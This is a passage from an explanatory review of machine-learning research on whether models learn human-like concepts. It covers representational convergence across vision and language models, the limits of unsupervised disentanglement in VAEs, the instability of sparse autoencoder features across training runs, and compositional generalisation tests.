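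Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, doubt that the spanning tree adds much. Every such tree includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that the vision and language models shared, so the supposedly global measure mostly repeats neighbour overlap with *k* = 1. The models shared more of the other links than chance predicts, but no trend with model size was established.

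Shi and colleagues also question the correction that removed the CKA trend. When researchers calibrate the best match over all layers, the threshold tends to depend on the pair of layers with the highest chance score, and that score can grow faster with model size than the real score does. In the LLaMA family of language models, calibration turned a rising trend of 0.68 into a falling one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues used a middle layer or the last layer throughout, calibration did not reverse the trend. They consider global convergence an open question.

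Even neighbour overlap depends on how many items a test contains. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke and colleagues found that it drops sharply on much larger collections if *k*, the number of neighbours compared, stays fixed. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to the fact that a fixed *k* covers a smaller share of a larger collection. Ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of about a thousand pictures, but the nearest 0.001% of a million. For a photograph of a beagle, the nearest 1% might include other dogs, while the nearest 0.001% might include only beagles in nearly the same pose. When *k* grows with the collection, the overlap stays roughly stable.

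The best-supported conclusion is that vision and language models partly agree on coarse groups of similar items, and that more capable models agree more, though an overlap of 0.16 is far from a common set of concepts. Agreement on coarse groups is still useful here, because two systems can share the concept "dog" without agreeing on exactly how similar a beagle is to a wolf.

One reason models agree may be that objects have the same attributes whichever model describes them. Bangachev and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-describe each representation as a combination of a few features from a long list. These descriptions often agreed better across vision and language models than the original representations did. In tests on single English words, models also agreed more about common words than rare ones. The disagreement shrank roughly with the square root of a word's frequency,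 as expected if scarce data left random errors in each model. If this explanation is right, more data should bring models closer together, and rare concepts should converge last.

### Language models before and after training

Similarity between two trained models doesn't show that training caused it. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models with untrained, randomly initialised versions, using 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Average CKA between models fell from 0.864 for the untrained networks to 0.612 for the trained ones, and neighbour overlap (*k* = 5) fell from 0.592 to 0.435. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the transformer architecture the models share, and that training makes the models less alike.

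Their CKA scores lack Gröger and colleagues' correction, but width can't explain the result for neighbour overlap, since chance alone would give less than 0.01. The choice of layer is a more serious complication. Elsewhere in the paper, the middle layers have a CKA of 0.944, which is higher than the average for untrained networks, so comparing those layers might give a different result. The result also concerns models with the same basic design, so it doesn't explain agreement between a vision model and a language model, which have no common input to pass along before training.

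The same study found that several models contained information about whether they would answer a question correctly, but their answers barely depended on it. Usama and Chang trained a probe to predict this from one model's internal activity, then applied it to other models. It was right 66% of the time, slightly better than the 62.9% they would get by always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the part of the activity that carried this information, only 1.5% of the tested answers changed, or 5.5% in a version with more questions.

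The models were also more similar on questions that most of them got wrong (average CKA 0.897) than on questions that most got right (0.830). Mathematics was an exception, with the models more similar on the easier questions. Usama and Chang suggest that this is because arithmetic allows few correct methods while other subjects allow many, but they have not tested this explanation.

Shared structure might therefore reflect a shared design or shared confusion. It also doesn't settle what the models represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) argues this using a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If an internal state occurs whenever a system sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in poor light, the correlation alone doesn't show whether the state means "dog" or "dog or badly lit horse". Landau and Keren think the answer depends on what the rest of the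 system uses the state for, and similarity measures don't capture this. For example, two classifiers that had both learned Pochinkov's colour shortcut would agree perfectly with each other.

### Do the shared features match human ones?

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, examined the content of what models share. They took 162 vision models and 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. For each model they made a table *S* of the similarities between every pair of photographs, then approximated it with 50 dimensions:

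*S* ≈ *WW*ᵀ, with no negative entries in *W*

Each column of *W* is one dimension, a list of how strongly each photograph expresses some property. One dimension might have high values for animals and another for red objects.

The universality of a dimension is how strongly it reappears in the other models. For each pair of models, Mahner and colleagues matched the dimensions one to one to maximize total agreement. They averaged each dimension's agreement with its partners in the other 161 models and corrected for chance. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that the dimension recurs exactly in every other model. The 8,100 scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated analyses of the same model agreed only to about 0.84, which is a more realistic maximum than 1. Untrained networks scored near the bottom, so training clearly produced the shared structure here, unlike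 in the language-model study.

People then looked at the 64 photographs with the highest values on each of 1,059 dimensions and judged whether the photographs shared an object or concept, a visual appearance, both, or neither. They found no pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% involved an object or concept. People are therefore much more likely to understand the features that many models share.

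Mahner and colleagues also used a dataset in which people saw three objects and picked the odd one out. Models with more universal dimensions predicted these choices better, with a correlation of 0.76 across the 162 models. The correlation was similar, 0.74, for predicting activity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted 42% of the human choices and the less universal half 37%, while guessing would give 33%. Universal dimensions are therefore consistently linked to human judgement, but they predict it only weakly on their own.

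When Mahner and colleagues removed dimensions one at a time, the universal ones mattered no more to a model's pattern of similarities than the unusual ones. A vision model can contain many concepts that people recognise and still organise much of its visual input by features that people find meaningless. The analysis did not test which kind of dimension the models rely on for their answers.

The origin of the human-like dimensions is less clear. Among networks trained on the same labelled images, architecture made no significant difference to universality. Across models, universality was not correlated with the number of parameters or with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification. Narrow training reduced it. In a group of 25 networks with the same architecture and training images, those that learned to classify objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those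 that learned tasks such as removing noise, though all 25 scored low compared with the full set. In another group, a network trained only on faces scored about half as high as networks trained on varied objects. Universality rose in most models after further training on human similarity judgements.

These results suggest that broad experience of everyday objects matters more than the details of a network's design. They also show that human concepts can enter a model through its training data, without concept labels at test time or a designer's list, because people decide which objects to photograph and often collect training images category by category. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their models mostly suit tasks people find useful and that their photographs show everyday objects, so some possible vision systems may not share the same dimensions.

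Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, found a closer connection between capability and alignment. They tested how well a weighted combination of one vision model's features could predict another model's features, and brain activity in people looking at the same pictures. The better models did on ImageNet, the better their features predicted one another's and the brain activity. In some higher visual areas, the typical model reached about 60% of the best score possible given the noise in the recordings.

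Yu and colleagues probably disagree with Mahner and colleagues partly because they use different measures. Yu and colleagues reweight the features before comparing them, so a model can score well if the right information is easy to recover, even when it is mixed across features, while universality requires the same separate dimensions to reappear. Better models may contain more of the same information without dividing it into the same concepts.

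Language models allow a more direct comparison with how people categorize things. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani and colleagues (2025) used data from classic psychology experiments covering about a thousand items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. They automatically sorted the models' representations of the words into the same number of groups, which matched the human categories well above chance. BERT, a small model from 2018, sometimes did better than much larger and newer models, so size was not the deciding factor.

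The models did worse on typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, and they make similar judgments about most everyday categories. Shani and colleagues compared these ratings with how close each word was to its category's name in the models, and generally found weak correlations. The models captured the rough boundaries of categories but much less of their internal structure. By the study's measure, the models also compressed the items more efficiently than human categories do, which suggests that people keep distinctions for reasons other than compression.

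The original test used the fixed representation that a model gives each word before processing its context, and later layers might capture typicality better. The boundaries may match simply because people wrote the training text.

### Human-like, then alien?

Models may have human-like concepts only within a certain range of ability. Chris Olah, a pioneer of research into what neural networks compute internally, made this conjecture in conversations that Evan Hubinger reported in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). In his account, the simplest models are easy to understand, but somewhat stronger ones have confused concepts because they lack the capacity for the concepts people use. Models' concepts become clear and familiar as they approach human ability, then increasingly alien as they surpass it.

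The studies of convergence can't show whether such a turning point exists, because none of them includes a leading system of 2026. They require access to a model's internal activity, so they mostly use models with public weights. The comparisons of vision and language models use 12 language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, released in 2022 and 2023, with up to 65 billion parameters. Usama and Chang's language models date mainly from 2024 and have 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, though the comparison with untrained networks stops at 14 billion. Shani and colleagues' models also go up to about 72 billion. The 162 vision models are image encoders, not general-purpose assistants.

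Chess provides a narrow test beyond human ability. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal activity for concepts that people might not know. They looked for directions in that activity that separated AlphaZero's preferred line of play from worse alternatives in the same position.

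They kept a concept only if it passed two tests. First, a weaker version of AlphaZero had to get better at choosing moves after training on positions that illustrated the concept, which showed that the concept could be taught. Second, the concept had to fit AlphaZero's games better than human games, which suggested that it was new to people.

Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, all four did better on new positions based on the same ideas. With so few players, practice may explain part of the gain, but the result suggests that people can learn at least some concepts from a system that surpasses them.

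This partly supports Olah's conjecture, since AlphaZero used patterns that were rare in human play. It also suggests that "alien" concepts may not stay alien, because a concept can be unfamiliar without being beyond human understanding. This evidence is limited, because Schut and colleagues discarded concepts that they could not teach to another network, and these probably included any that no person could grasp.

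## Can unlabelled data determine the right concepts?

The human-like features that vision models share probably come largely from people's choice of photographs. Other researchers try to get such features from the training objective, using unlabelled data. They aim for a disentangled representation, in which separate parts encode separate factors of variation in the data, such as an object's position and its colour. Moving the object should then change only one part of the representation.

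### The variational autoencoder

Most of this work uses the variational autoencoder (VAE), the kind of network that blended long and short sleeves in Pochinkov's example. A VAE has two halves. The encoder turns an image *x* into a few latent variables *z*, but with some noise: for each latent variable *j* it outputs a mean *μⱼ* and a standard deviation *σⱼ*, and draws a value from the bell curve (Gaussian) that they define. The decoder then tries to reconstruct the image from these values. Training a β-VAE minimises

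loss = E[−log p(*x* | *z*)] + *β* × KL(q(*z* | *x*) ‖ p(*z*))

The first term is the reconstruction error, averaged over the encoder's random draws. It is small when the decoder gives the original image a high probability. In the second term, q(*z* | *x*) is the encoder's distribution for this image, and p(*z*) is a fixed distribution, the prior, in which the latent variables are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the encoder's distribution departs from the prior:

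KL = ½ Σⱼ (*μⱼ*² + *σⱼ*² − 1 − ln *σⱼ*²)

A latent variable incurs no penalty if its mean is always 0 and its standard deviation is 1, but then it is pure noise and gives the decoder no information. For the variable to transmit an object's position, its mean has to change with the position and its noise has to shrink. If the drawn values still have an overall variance of 1, a latent variable with noise *σ* incurs an average penalty of −log₂ *σ* bits, which is one bit for *σ* = ½ and two bits for *σ* = ¼. The second term therefore penalizes information, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. An ordinary VAE has *β* = 1, and a β-VAE usually has a higher value.

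Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, set out the usual reason for expecting a higher price to separate factors. Averaged over a dataset, the penalty is the sum of three quantities:

- the mutual information, which is how much the latent variables reveal about the image;
- the distance of each latent variable's overall distribution from the prior;
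- the total correlation, which is how far the latent variables are from being independent of one another.

Researchers expected the penalty on total correlation to favour a separate latent variable for each concept. If position and colour vary independently in the data, giving each its own latent variable adds no total correlation, whereas two latent variables that both track position will usually be correlated. Raising *β* also increases the penalty on mutual information, which tends to blur the reconstructions.

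### Rotating two factors

Independence is not enough to identify the factors. Suppose *z*₁ is a shape's position and *z*₂ is its colour, on a scale from blue to red, and both are independent standard Gaussians. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates:

*u*₁ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and *u*₂ = (*z*₂ − *z*₁)/√2

The probability density of position and colour depends only on the sum of their squares:

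p(*z*₁, *z*₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(*z*₁² + *z*₂²)/2)

Rotation preserves areas, and *u*₁² + *u*₂² equals *z*₁² + *z*₂², so the new coordinates have the same density as the old ones. They too are independent standard Gaussians, with zero total correlation. A decoder that receives *u*₁ and *u*₂ can recover the position as (*u*₁ − *u*₂)/√2 and the colour as (*u*₁ + *u*₂)/√2, then draw the same picture. Every image therefore has the same probability under both descriptions. But raising *u*₁ by one unit moves the shape 0.71 units to the right and makes it 0.71 units redder.

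This rotation works because the factors are Gaussian. If position and colour were spread evenly between 0 and 1, their possible combinations would fill a square, and turning it by 45 degrees would produce a diamond. When *u*₁ is near its minimum or maximum, *u*₂ can take only a narrow range of values, so the new coordinates are not independent. For this reason, linear independent component analysis, a classic method for unmixing signals, can recover independent factors if at most one of them is Gaussian.

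This defence fails because a neural network can also bend the axes. It can stretch each evenly spread factor into a Gaussian, rotate the pair, and squeeze each result back into the range from 0 to 1. A position of 0.84 and a colour of 0.50 then become 0.76 and 0.24. Changing only the colour to 0.84 gives 0.92 and 0.50. Both coordinates have changed, yet across the dataset they are still independent and evenly spread.

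Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved the general result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any two or more independent factors with a joint density p(*z*) = ∏ p(*zᵢ*), there are infinitely many one-to-one functions *f* for which *f*(*z*) has the same distribution as *z*, but every coordinate of *f*(*z*) depends on every factor (∂*fᵢ*/∂*uⱼ* ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all *i* and *j*). A method that receives only images can't determine whether they were generated from *z* or from *f*(*z*), and a representation that is disentangled for one is entangled for the other. The theorem about natural latents doesn't distinguish them either, because it concerns only the total information, which is the same in both.

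The result rules out a method that works on arbitrary data. Disentanglement is still possible if the model has an inductive bias towards a certain kind of factor and the data come from factors of that kind.

### Twelve thousand models

Existing methods might contain suitable biases by luck, so Locatello and colleagues also ran a large experiment. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets, with six penalty strengths per method and 50 random seeds per combination. A seed fixes the arbitrary choices in training, such as the starting weights. One method was the β-VAE, and most of the others encouraged independence more directly, for example by penalising total correlation alone. All the networks had the same architecture and ten latent variables. The datasets were simple images of cars, toys, small shapes and the like, with known underlying factors.

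The researchers used these known factors to score each model in six ways. One score, the mutual information gap, measures how much more information the most informative latent variable carries about a factor than the second most informative one. In the rotation example, the gap is zero because *u*₁ and *u*₂ are equally informative about position.

On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Poorly tuned runs often beat well-tuned ones because they had a luckier seed.

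Without labels, people also can't reliably recognise a lucky run, because reconstruction error and other label-free measures didn't consistently track disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues tried choosing the penalty that scored best in one case and reusing it with a new seed. The result matched or beat a randomly chosen model 81% of the time on the same dataset, but only 59% on a different dataset, and 55% on a different dataset with a different score as well. All six scores require the true factors, so choosing a model for its high score uses labels.

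As intended, the penalties made the values sampled by the encoders largely uncorrelated. But the encoder's means, which people normally use as the representation, generally became more correlated as the penalty increased. Higher disentanglement scores also didn't reliably help a classifier learn from fewer examples. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that a representation can count as disentangled by one score but not by another. The theorem isn't limited to small networks or toy images, but the percentages come from these and may not carry over to larger systems.

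### Assumptions that rule out the rotation

The most direct remedy is to label a few images. Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning*, trained a VAE that gives each object in a scene its own set of latent variables, with some reserved for shape, some for colour and so on. With labels on 700 of 70,000 images (1%), it identified size correctly 88% of the time and shape 71%, but colour only 22%. Reaching 79% on colour took labels on about 15% of the images. The scenes have eight colours but only three shapes and two sizes, so random guessing would also do worst on colour. This method is ordinary concept supervision with fewer labels, and someone still has to list the concepts.

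Pairs of images that differ in only a few factors can replace the labels. If a shape moves and keeps its colour, *z*₁ changes and *z*₂ stays the same, but *u*₁ and *u*₂ both change. Given some pairs that differ only in position and others that differ only in colour, a learner that prefers as few latent variables as possible to change will reject the rotation. Nobody has to say which factor changed, but whoever collects the pairs decides what stays fixed, and therefore what counts as a single factor. Pairs of consecutive video frames are easier to collect, but the factors are whatever tends to change separately from one frame to the next. A walking person's arms and legs swing together, so video of people walking may not be enough to separate them.

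Interventions and changes of environment provide a similar clue for whole groups of images. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, give a common mathematical form to methods of this kind. Each recorded condition *a* changes how often different concept values *c* occur, while the rule that turns concepts into observations stays the same. The useful information is the contrast with a reference condition *a*₀:

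log p(*c* | *a*) − log p(*c* | *a*₀)

Under their assumptions, two models that match the data in every observed condition can differ only by a transformation of the concepts that preserves these contrasts.

For example, suppose the shapes' positions have a variance of 4 in a second condition, while their colours vary as before. Position and colour are still independent, but *u*₁ and *u*₂ now have a covariance of −1.5, so a learner that requires independence in both conditions rejects the 45-degree rotation. If the second condition instead moved every shape to the right, the rotated coordinates would stay independent and only their means would change. To reject the rotation, the learner would then also have to assume that the intervention affected a single factor. People contribute knowledge here by choosing the interventions and assuming that their effects are narrow. Excluding every nonlinear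 alternative generally requires more than two conditions.

A learner can also look for sparse mechanisms, in which each factor directly affects few others. Suppose a shape's distance from the centre halves at every step and its colour doesn't change. The next value of each factor then depends only on its own current value. In the rotated description, the next value of each coordinate depends on both coordinates. For example, the next value of *u*₁ is 0.75*u*₁ + 0.25*u*₂. A learner that prefers fewer dependencies will therefore choose position and colour, unless both change at the same rate, which makes the rotated description just as sparse. This approach needs less human input than choosing pairs or interventions, but it assumes that the concepts people use have few direct effects on one another. This assumption is plausible for solid objects, which mostly interact when they touch, but less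 so for concepts like "health" and "wealth".

An *additive decoder* builds the assumption into the network. It draws a separate picture from each latent variable, or group of them, and adds the pictures together:

*x* = *g*₁(*z*₁) + *g*₂(*z*₂)

An additive decoder suits images of two objects in different places. After a rotation, the effect of *u*₁ on a pixel generally depends on *u*₂, which an additive decoder can't reproduce. The interaction is ½(*g*₂″ − *g*₁″), so it vanishes only if both pictures have the same curvature. The decoder doesn't suit position and colour, because the pixels that a shape's colour affects depend on the shape's position. It also fails where one object hides part of another. A designer who chooses this decoder decides that the units are things that occupy separate places.

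In *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, Jung, Lee and Hong (2025) moved this decision from the architecture to a rule for mixing images. Their system encodes two images as *K* parts each, combines parts from both, and decodes the mixture. The decoded image has to look realistic according to a separate, pre-trained image generator. Encoding that image again also has to roughly recover the combined parts. Otherwise, the decoder could ignore them and produce any realistic image.

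The mixing rule depends on the kind of factor. For attributes, each numbered part comes from one image or the other, because a face needs exactly one nose. For objects, the mix can use any *K* of the 2*K* parts, because a scene can contain two balls. A user who wants both assigns some parts to each rule. Jung and colleagues report the best result on a standard disentanglement score for attributes, and results comparable with specialised methods for objects. The method needs no labelled images, but the user has to know in advance whether the factors are attributes, objects or both.

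The attribute rule alone can't exclude the rotation. Since *u*₁ and *u*₂ are independent, combining *u*₁ from one image with *u*₂ from another gives another ordinary image, which encodes back to the same values. When the method separates independent attributes, something else in the system must be contributing, such as the design of the networks.

### Does orthogonality make supervision unnecessary?

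Simon and colleagues propose a condition on how factors affect the image, which they call functional orthogonality:

(∂*x*/∂*zᵢ*) · (∂*x*/∂*zⱼ*) = 0 for all *i* ≠ *j*

Each derivative is a list with one number per pixel for how much that pixel changes when the factor changes slightly. To compute the product, one multiplies the two lists pixel by pixel and adds the results. The product is zero, for instance, if the factors change different pixels or if their effects on shared pixels cancel out in the sum.

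Let *a* and *b* be the effects of position and colour, and suppose they are orthogonal. The rotated coordinates have the effects (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*b* − *a*)/√2, whose dot product is (|*b*|² − |*a*|²)/2. Requiring orthogonal effects therefore rules out this rotation unless position and colour change the image equally strongly.

The proofs cover that case as well by adding a condition on the data. In one version, the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian. The other version allows correlated factors, provided each has a limited range and every combination of values can occur, so that the possible combinations form a box.

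The proof for the slider version compares two models that produce the same data. The translation between them has to map one box onto the other, with faces going to faces and edges to edges. Because both models are orthogonal, their axes at any point differ only by a rotation or reflection, apart from scale. Along an edge, the matching faces force the axes to be the same up to order and direction. A further assumption extends this to the whole box. Roughly, how the axes turn when several factors change together must be determined by how they turn when each factor changes alone. The data then determine every factor up to its order, direction and scale.

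Simon and colleagues tested the theory on 720 models with three, six or nine factors, using artificial data that met its assumptions. Models trained with and without an orthogonality penalty fitted the data equally well, but only those with the penalty came close to recovering the true factors. They did about as well when the factors were dependent as when they were independent. This confirms that the theory works when its assumptions hold, but artificial data can't show how often they hold for photographs.

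The theory may also explain why VAEs sometimes disentangle. Normalising flows, networks that reversibly turn data into independent Gaussian variables, are under the same pressure towards independence but usually don't disentangle. A VAE also adds separate noise to each latent variable. If position must be encoded precisely and colour only roughly, the best noise is narrow along the position axis and wide along the colour axis. If the latent variables were rotated so that each mixed position and colour, this noise would be correlated between them, and the encoder can't produce correlated noise.

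When Simon and colleagues gave a β-VAE more flexible noise, its average mutual information gap fell from 0.11 to 0.04 on one set of images and from 0.23 to 0.06 on another. Scores varied widely between the ten seeds, but all five measures fell on both sets. This suggests that the independence penalty was probably not the main reason for the β-VAE's successes.

Simon and colleagues' result is consistent with Locatello and colleagues' theorem, under which unsupervised disentanglement requires assumptions about both the model and the data, although Simon and colleagues present it as a challenge to the claim that such disentanglement is impossible. They assume orthogonality in the model and freely moving sliders in the data. The training needs no labels, but the definition of a factor is itself a form of specification. Their appendix describes orthogonality as a "definitional criterion" for a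 meaningful concept, rather than a property that researchers should expect to verify in a dataset.

People's concepts don't always meet this criterion. For example, enlarging an object and bringing it closer to the camera change nearly the same pixels in nearly the same way, so the two effects are almost parallel. Brightening a lamp and making the wall it lights paler also have similar effects. People easily distinguish the two concepts in each pair, but a method that requires orthogonal factors has to describe the images using different ones.

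The factors also depend on which situations the data cover. Simon and colleagues give the example of a ball on a field. Two straight-line coordinates or a distance and an angle can describe its position, and both descriptions are orthogonal. On a rectangular field, the straight-line coordinates can vary freely, so the method selects them. If a camera records only balls between one and two metres away within a quarter circle, distance and angle can vary freely, so the method selects those instead. People could use either description in both cases.

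Whether two factors have orthogonal effects depends on the units of measurement. Effects of (1, 1) and (1, −1) on two pixels are orthogonal, but if a different camera doubles the reading of the first pixel, they become (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose dot product is 3, so they are no longer orthogonal. The choice of sensor or image format can therefore change which factors qualify.

### Red apples

Human concepts are often correlated, which is a problem for methods that look for independent factors. Tiwari and colleagues give the example of "apple" and "red". Suppose half the pictures in a collection show apples, 70% of the apples are red, and 10% of the other objects are red. Knowing whether a picture shows an apple then provides about 0.3 bits of information about whether the object is red. A method that penalises total correlation would therefore penalise a model with one latent variable for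 each concept. The model could reduce the penalty by replacing "red" with "redder than usual for this kind of object", which is uncorrelated with "apple" but is not what people mean by red.

Simon and colleagues' slider version can tolerate this correlation, because green apples and red buses exist. They make the same point about altitude and temperature, which are correlated in nature, although a room high up a mountain can be heated. But a dataset may lack these rare combinations, as in the extreme example of Pochinkov's red rectangles and blue circles. Simon and colleagues accept that two factors that never vary separately can't be told apart without some supervision.

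Some combinations of concepts are missing from the world as well as from the dataset. "Apple" and "fruit" can't vary independently, because every apple is a fruit, and many human categories are nested like this. "Apple" also fits poorly with a theory of smoothly varying factors, since changing an apple into a bus alters its shape, texture and colour at once.

### Sparse autoencoders

Another approach is to look for concepts in a model that has already been trained. Sparse autoencoders, which Bangachev and colleagues used to compare models, do this by rewriting the activity in one layer as a mix of a few features:

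*z* = TopK(*W*(*x* − *b*)) and *x̂* = *Dz* + *b*

Here *x* is the layer's activity, a list of *N* numbers, and *z* contains one number for each of *K* features, where *K* is much larger than *N*. TopK keeps only the *k* largest of these numbers and sets the rest to zero. Each column of the dictionary *D* is the direction in the model's activity that represents one feature. Training adjusts *W*, *D* and *b* to make the reconstruction *x̂* as close as possible to *x*. Nobody supplies any concepts, but people often find that a feature responds to something recognisable, such as percentage signs. Many researchers hoped the method would produce a complete list of the concepts a model uses.

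That hope assumes the inventory is unique. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training sparse autoencoders on the same model and data with different random seeds. They paired the features of two runs to maximize the average similarity, and counted a pair as shared only if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both *W* and *D* (1 means the same direction).

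For Pythia, a language model with 160 million parameters, two runs shared 42% of about 33,000 features. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, two runs shared 30% of about 131,000 features. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features appeared in no other run.

Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One, which had no close match in the other run, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An automatically written description of it predicted its activity well. Shared features were easier to describe on average, but each run missed some features that people could understand.

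Agreement between runs increased with longer training and decreased with longer feature lists. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with an older design that encourages sparsity through a penalty instead of TopK. This may help explain why earlier studies, which used the older design with shorter lists, found more than 90% of features shared between runs on GPT-2. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) likewise reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed, though it compared only two.

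Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, explain this ambiguity as in disentanglement. They treat a model's internal activity as data generated by unknown concepts, and ask which explanations would produce the same data. In a small example, the activity is *u* or *v*, each half the time. One explanation has two equally common concepts, one that always causes *u* and one that always causes *v*. In another, concept *A* occurs three-quarters of the time and causes *u* in two-thirds of those cases and *v* in the rest, while concept *B* occurs the rest of the time and always causes *v*. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, but they differ on which concept is present when *v* occurs. Under the first it can only be the concept that causes *v*, while under the second *A* and *B* are equally likely.

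The main theorem reduces the problem to finding which transformations of the concepts are compatible with the assumptions about how concepts are distributed, and which are compatible with the assumptions about how they combine to produce the activity. The concepts are determined only up to the transformations compatible with both. For example, a rotation is compatible with both if the concepts are independent standard Gaussians and combine linearly. Changing either assumption, such as by requiring non-Gaussian concepts, can rule out the rotation. The theory shows which assumptions a method needs for a unique answer, but that answer could still be one that no person would recognise.

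*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that even with a fixed dictionary of features, two encoders can reconstruct the activity equally well while reporting different features. Suppose the dictionary has a feature for "red" in the direction (1, 0), one for "round" in the direction (0, 1), and one for "red and round" halfway between them. Two different pairs of features then describe the activity (2, 1) exactly. It could be two units of "red" plus one of "round", or one unit of "red" plus √2 of "red and round".

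Nelson and colleagues show that the data determine the features almost uniquely if features that occur together point in nearly perpendicular directions and the data contain varied enough combinations of features. This requires that no two features always occur together, much as no two of Simon and colleagues' sliders may be locked together. Two modified sparse autoencoders based on this theory were more stable and reconstructed the activity better than the standard TopK design. Nelson and colleagues regard agreement between runs as a minimum requirement, since runs that disagree can't all have found the true concepts. But agreement doesn't prove that the concepts are true, and there is no list of true concepts to check them against.

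Some of the disagreement may matter less than the percentages suggest. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activity and for the model's predictions. Each unstable feature has little effect alone, and most respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text, but as a group they reflect structure that recurs from run to run. In artificial data with known features, the sparse autoencoders could recover the right plane or other low-dimensional subspace, but they divided it into different features with each seed. This is the rotation problem again, since the data determine the plane but not the axes within it. Researchers trying to locate a concept in a model may therefore have more success looking for a subspace than for a single feature.

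## Do disentangled representations generalise as people do?

Many researchers hoped that a model that recovers the right factors, with one latent variable encoding shape and another encoding colour, would also correctly handle new combinations of familiar parts. This ability is called compositional generalisation. *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero, Ludwig and colleagues, 2021) compares it with what people do. Someone who has only seen blue squares and red circles can still recognise a red square. Testing for compositional generalisation is one way to check that a model both contains a concept and relies on it in new situations.

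### The withheld-combination test

The standard test leaves some combinations out of the training data and tries the model on them afterwards. With three shapes and three colours, it might look like this:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | training | training | test |
| Ellipse | training | training | training |
| Heart | training | training | training |

The training data include squares in two colours and two other shapes in blue, so both the shape and the colour of a blue square are familiar to the model. Pochinkov's red rectangles and blue circles were a harder case because each shape came in only one colour.

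When there are more factors, the difficulty depends on how much is missing. Montero and colleagues used simple white shapes that varied in shape, size, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. For the easiest test, they divided each factor into three ranges and withheld one of the 243 combinations. For a harder test they withheld every square in the right half of the image, whatever its size, orientation or height, which is about a sixth of all the images. (A third test withheld everything in the right half. That requires a model to go beyond the values it has seen, so it isn't a test of recombination.)

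They trained ordinary VAEs, β-VAEs and a variant that penalises total correlation, both on these shapes and on coloured objects in a simulated room. Every model, including the entangled ones, could redraw the single missing combination, probably because the training data contained very similar images. None could redraw the larger missing range. More disentangled models did no better, but they made different mistakes. When the target was a square on the right, an entangled model tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while a disentangled one drew the most similar shape that had appeared there in training.

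Copying an image might not force a model to learn how factors combine, so Montero and colleagues also tried a task that required this. They gave the model two images and an instruction, such as to replace the shape in the first image with the one in the second. In the easiest test, the reconstruction error was about 37 on training images and 14 on withheld ones. In the harder test, it rose from 50 on training images to 346 on withheld ones, even though the model's representation was fairly well disentangled.

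These models were small, and their failure doesn't show what today's image generators can do. But disentanglement also brought no benefit in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning* (2022), which chose the missing images by random splits instead. According to *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023), both studies found that disentanglement in VAEs was either unrelated to compositional generalisation or associated with less of it.

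### Is the encoder or the decoder at fault?

An autoencoder could fail this test in two ways. The encoder might assign the wrong latent values to a square on the right, or the values might be correct but the decoder might draw the wrong image from them.

The 2021 study had already shown that the decoder could fail on its own. Montero and colleagues removed the encoder and gave the decoder the true value of every factor, which is a perfectly disentangled input. The decoder still couldn't generate images in the withheld range.

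In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) then looked at the encoder. They used the two-image task to get highly disentangled models and plotted where the encoders placed the withheld combinations. Many were among the latent values of familiar images. When a model had never seen a blue or purple pill shape, for example, it usually kept the colour and replaced the pill with a sphere.

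Encoders trained directly on the true factor values of every training image still made errors on the withheld combinations, even though this full concept supervision forces their output to be disentangled. Labelling a concept in every training example therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will recognise it in a new combination.

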